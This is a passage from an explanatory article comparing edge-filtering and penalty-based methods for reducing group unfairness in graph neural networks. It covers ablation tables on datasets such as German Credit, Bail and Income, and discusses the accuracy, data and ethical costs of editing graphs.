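| German Credit | 73.4 / 35.2 / 25.2 | 70.0 / 7.6 / 5.3 | 72.3 / 2.1 / 0.8 |
| Credit Defaulter | 73.7 / 12.9 / 10.6 | 76.1 / 2.3 / 2.2 | 78.1 / 1.6 / 1.1 |
| Bail | 84.6 / 7.4 / 5.0 | 84.4 / 7.3 / 6.5 | 85.0 / 2.8 / 3.9 |

In German Credit and Credit Defaulter, the penalty alone produced more than 80% of the reduction in the parity gap. In Bail, the penalty alone produced almost none of it, so nearly all of the reduction came from the new rule.

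The small gap on Credit Defaulter is less impressive than it looks, because it probably comes from giving nearly everyone the same prediction. The new rule's accuracy of 78.1% and F1 of 87.6% are almost exactly what a model would get by predicting that nobody will default.

### Is it the edges or the penalty?

On German Credit, Zhu and colleagues removed the average over neighbours, the fairness term, or both. The version with neither uses only each person's own features, so it is effectively an MLP.

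| Averages over neighbours | Fairness term | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 73.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| yes | no | 74.4 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| no | yes | 70.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| yes | yes | 72.3 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Averaging over neighbours raises the parity gap by about 3 points without the fairness term and by about 1 point with it, while the equal opportunity gap falls slightly in both cases. The rise in the parity gap agrees with the claim about homophily, but it is too small to explain the 35-point gap of the ordinary GCN. The ordinary GCN also has no fairness term, and it averages over the same segregated neighbourhoods as the model tested here without one. That model, however, adds each person's own features back in every round, which may explain much of the difference between their gaps.

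In another test, Zhu and colleagues gave more weight to making neighbours alike. The parity gap rose in German Credit, where neighbours usually have the same gender, and fell in Bail, where race is almost unrelated to which nodes are connected. The averaging calculation predicts this pattern, though the two graphs also differ in label homophily.

In August 2026, Lu and colleagues published the most direct comparison of changing edges and adding penalties. Their filter targets edges within a group that are either in a triangle or connected to a well-connected person. In each round of message passing, it ignores each targeted edge with a probability of 10% to 30%, and otherwise reduces the edge's weight to between 70% and 90%. Training also penalizes the parity gap, and this penalty grows over the first 100 training passes. They use four familiar graphs and Income, a similarity graph of 14,821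 people from US census data. On Income, the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and race is the sensitive attribute.

They then removed one part at a time, or filtered the same number of edges at random. Each cell gives the parity gap and the equal opportunity gap:

| Graph | Full method | Without penalty | Without filter | Random filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 2.3 / 9.1 | 6.5 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 19.4 | 7.4 / 9.2 |
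| German Credit | 3.1 / 6.4 | 4.5 / 2.6 | 1.7 / 4.6 | 2.1 / 4.2 |
| Credit Defaulter | 1.5 / 2.8 | 8.9 / 17.4 | 1.1 / 1.7 | 1.2 / 2.8 |
| Income | 3.4 / 3.1 | 21.8 / 11.8 | 2.9 / 4.2 | 3.3 / 4.2 |
| Pokec-n | 1.1 / 3.3 | 0.6 / 1.3 | 1.4 / 4.9 | 1.1 / 3.9 |

On Credit Defaulter and Income, nearly all of the benefit comes from the penalty. Removing the penalty makes the parity gap about six times as large, while removing the filter makes it slightly smaller. Random filtering gives a parity gap no larger than the full method's on every graph except NBA. The filter helps somewhat more with equal opportunity, where removing it widens the gap on three of the five graphs.

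The NBA graph is the only one where the filter clearly reduces the parity gap. But only a quarter of the players are in the test set, so changing the prediction for one player from outside the United States changes the gap by almost 4 points. The averages over ten runs are steadier, but a larger graph would be more convincing. Lu and colleagues conclude that targeted filtering and the training schedule together drive the gains, but these figures do not fully support that conclusion. Their comparison does not include an MLP, and they do not report homophily ratios before or after filtering.

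Zhang and colleagues attribute unfairness to homophily but leave the edges unchanged. They argue that rewiring mainly helps a model generalise and does not address fairness directly. Their method, EAGNN, adds three constraints to training. "Sufficiency" requires the model to learn enough about people in every group, "independence" requires that predictions not depend on group, and "separation" requires the same among people with the same true label. The last two correspond to statistical parity and a stricter form of equal opportunity, which generally conflict when the groups' true rates differ.

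Zhang and colleagues report that their method is fairer than competing methods on three graphs, two with sensitive ratios above 0.8 and one below. As with FMP, this suggests that a model can treat groups more equally without any change in homophily. The result doesn't show whether homophily caused the original gap, because the constraints limit any dependence on group, including dependence from the features.

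Testing whether increasing homophily makes predictions less fair would also be informative. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024), a survey, briefly describes an attack that makes a GNN less fair by inserting artificial nodes that increase homophily, but it does not specify whether this is label or sensitive homophily. The attack also selects its targets by how uncertain the model is about them, so even a successful attack would not isolate the effect of homophily.

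### What do these remedies cost?

Deleting edges can discard useful information. If the people whose data best predict Dana's repayment are mostly in her own group, deleting the edges to them makes her prediction worse, along with everyone else's. BeMap was less accurate than the GCN on all four graphs, by 2 to 8 points. The loss of accuracy is hardest to justify where an MLP would have been just as accurate with a smaller gap, which may be the case in the similarity graphs.

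All of these methods require data on which group each person belongs to. A lender that does not record race or gender could not tell which edges lie within a group, and guessing would introduce errors. Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues list the need for everyone's sensitive attribute as a key limitation of their method. Lu and colleagues' method needs the attribute only during training, whereas FMP uses it in the averaging step, so a lender would also have to know the group of each new applicant.

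One might also object that deleting ties misrepresents people's lives. If most of Dana's friends belong to her own group, a decision based on a graph in which half of them belong to the other group seems to rest on false information. The usual reply is that only the model's input changes. FairDrop, for example, makes a new copy of the graph for each training pass and leaves the original intact. Even an ordinary GCN reduces Dana's friendships to a weighted average, which is not a full account of her life. The objection hardly applies to German Credit or Bail, because the edges in those datasets do not represent relationships.

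The reply works better for loans than for friend suggestions. A lender can ignore some of Dana's contacts without affecting her friendships. But when a social network trains its suggestions on an edited graph, people may accept them, and the edit then influences who knows whom. A platform that wants more contact between groups may intend this effect, but it needs a better justification than the claim that only the input has changed.
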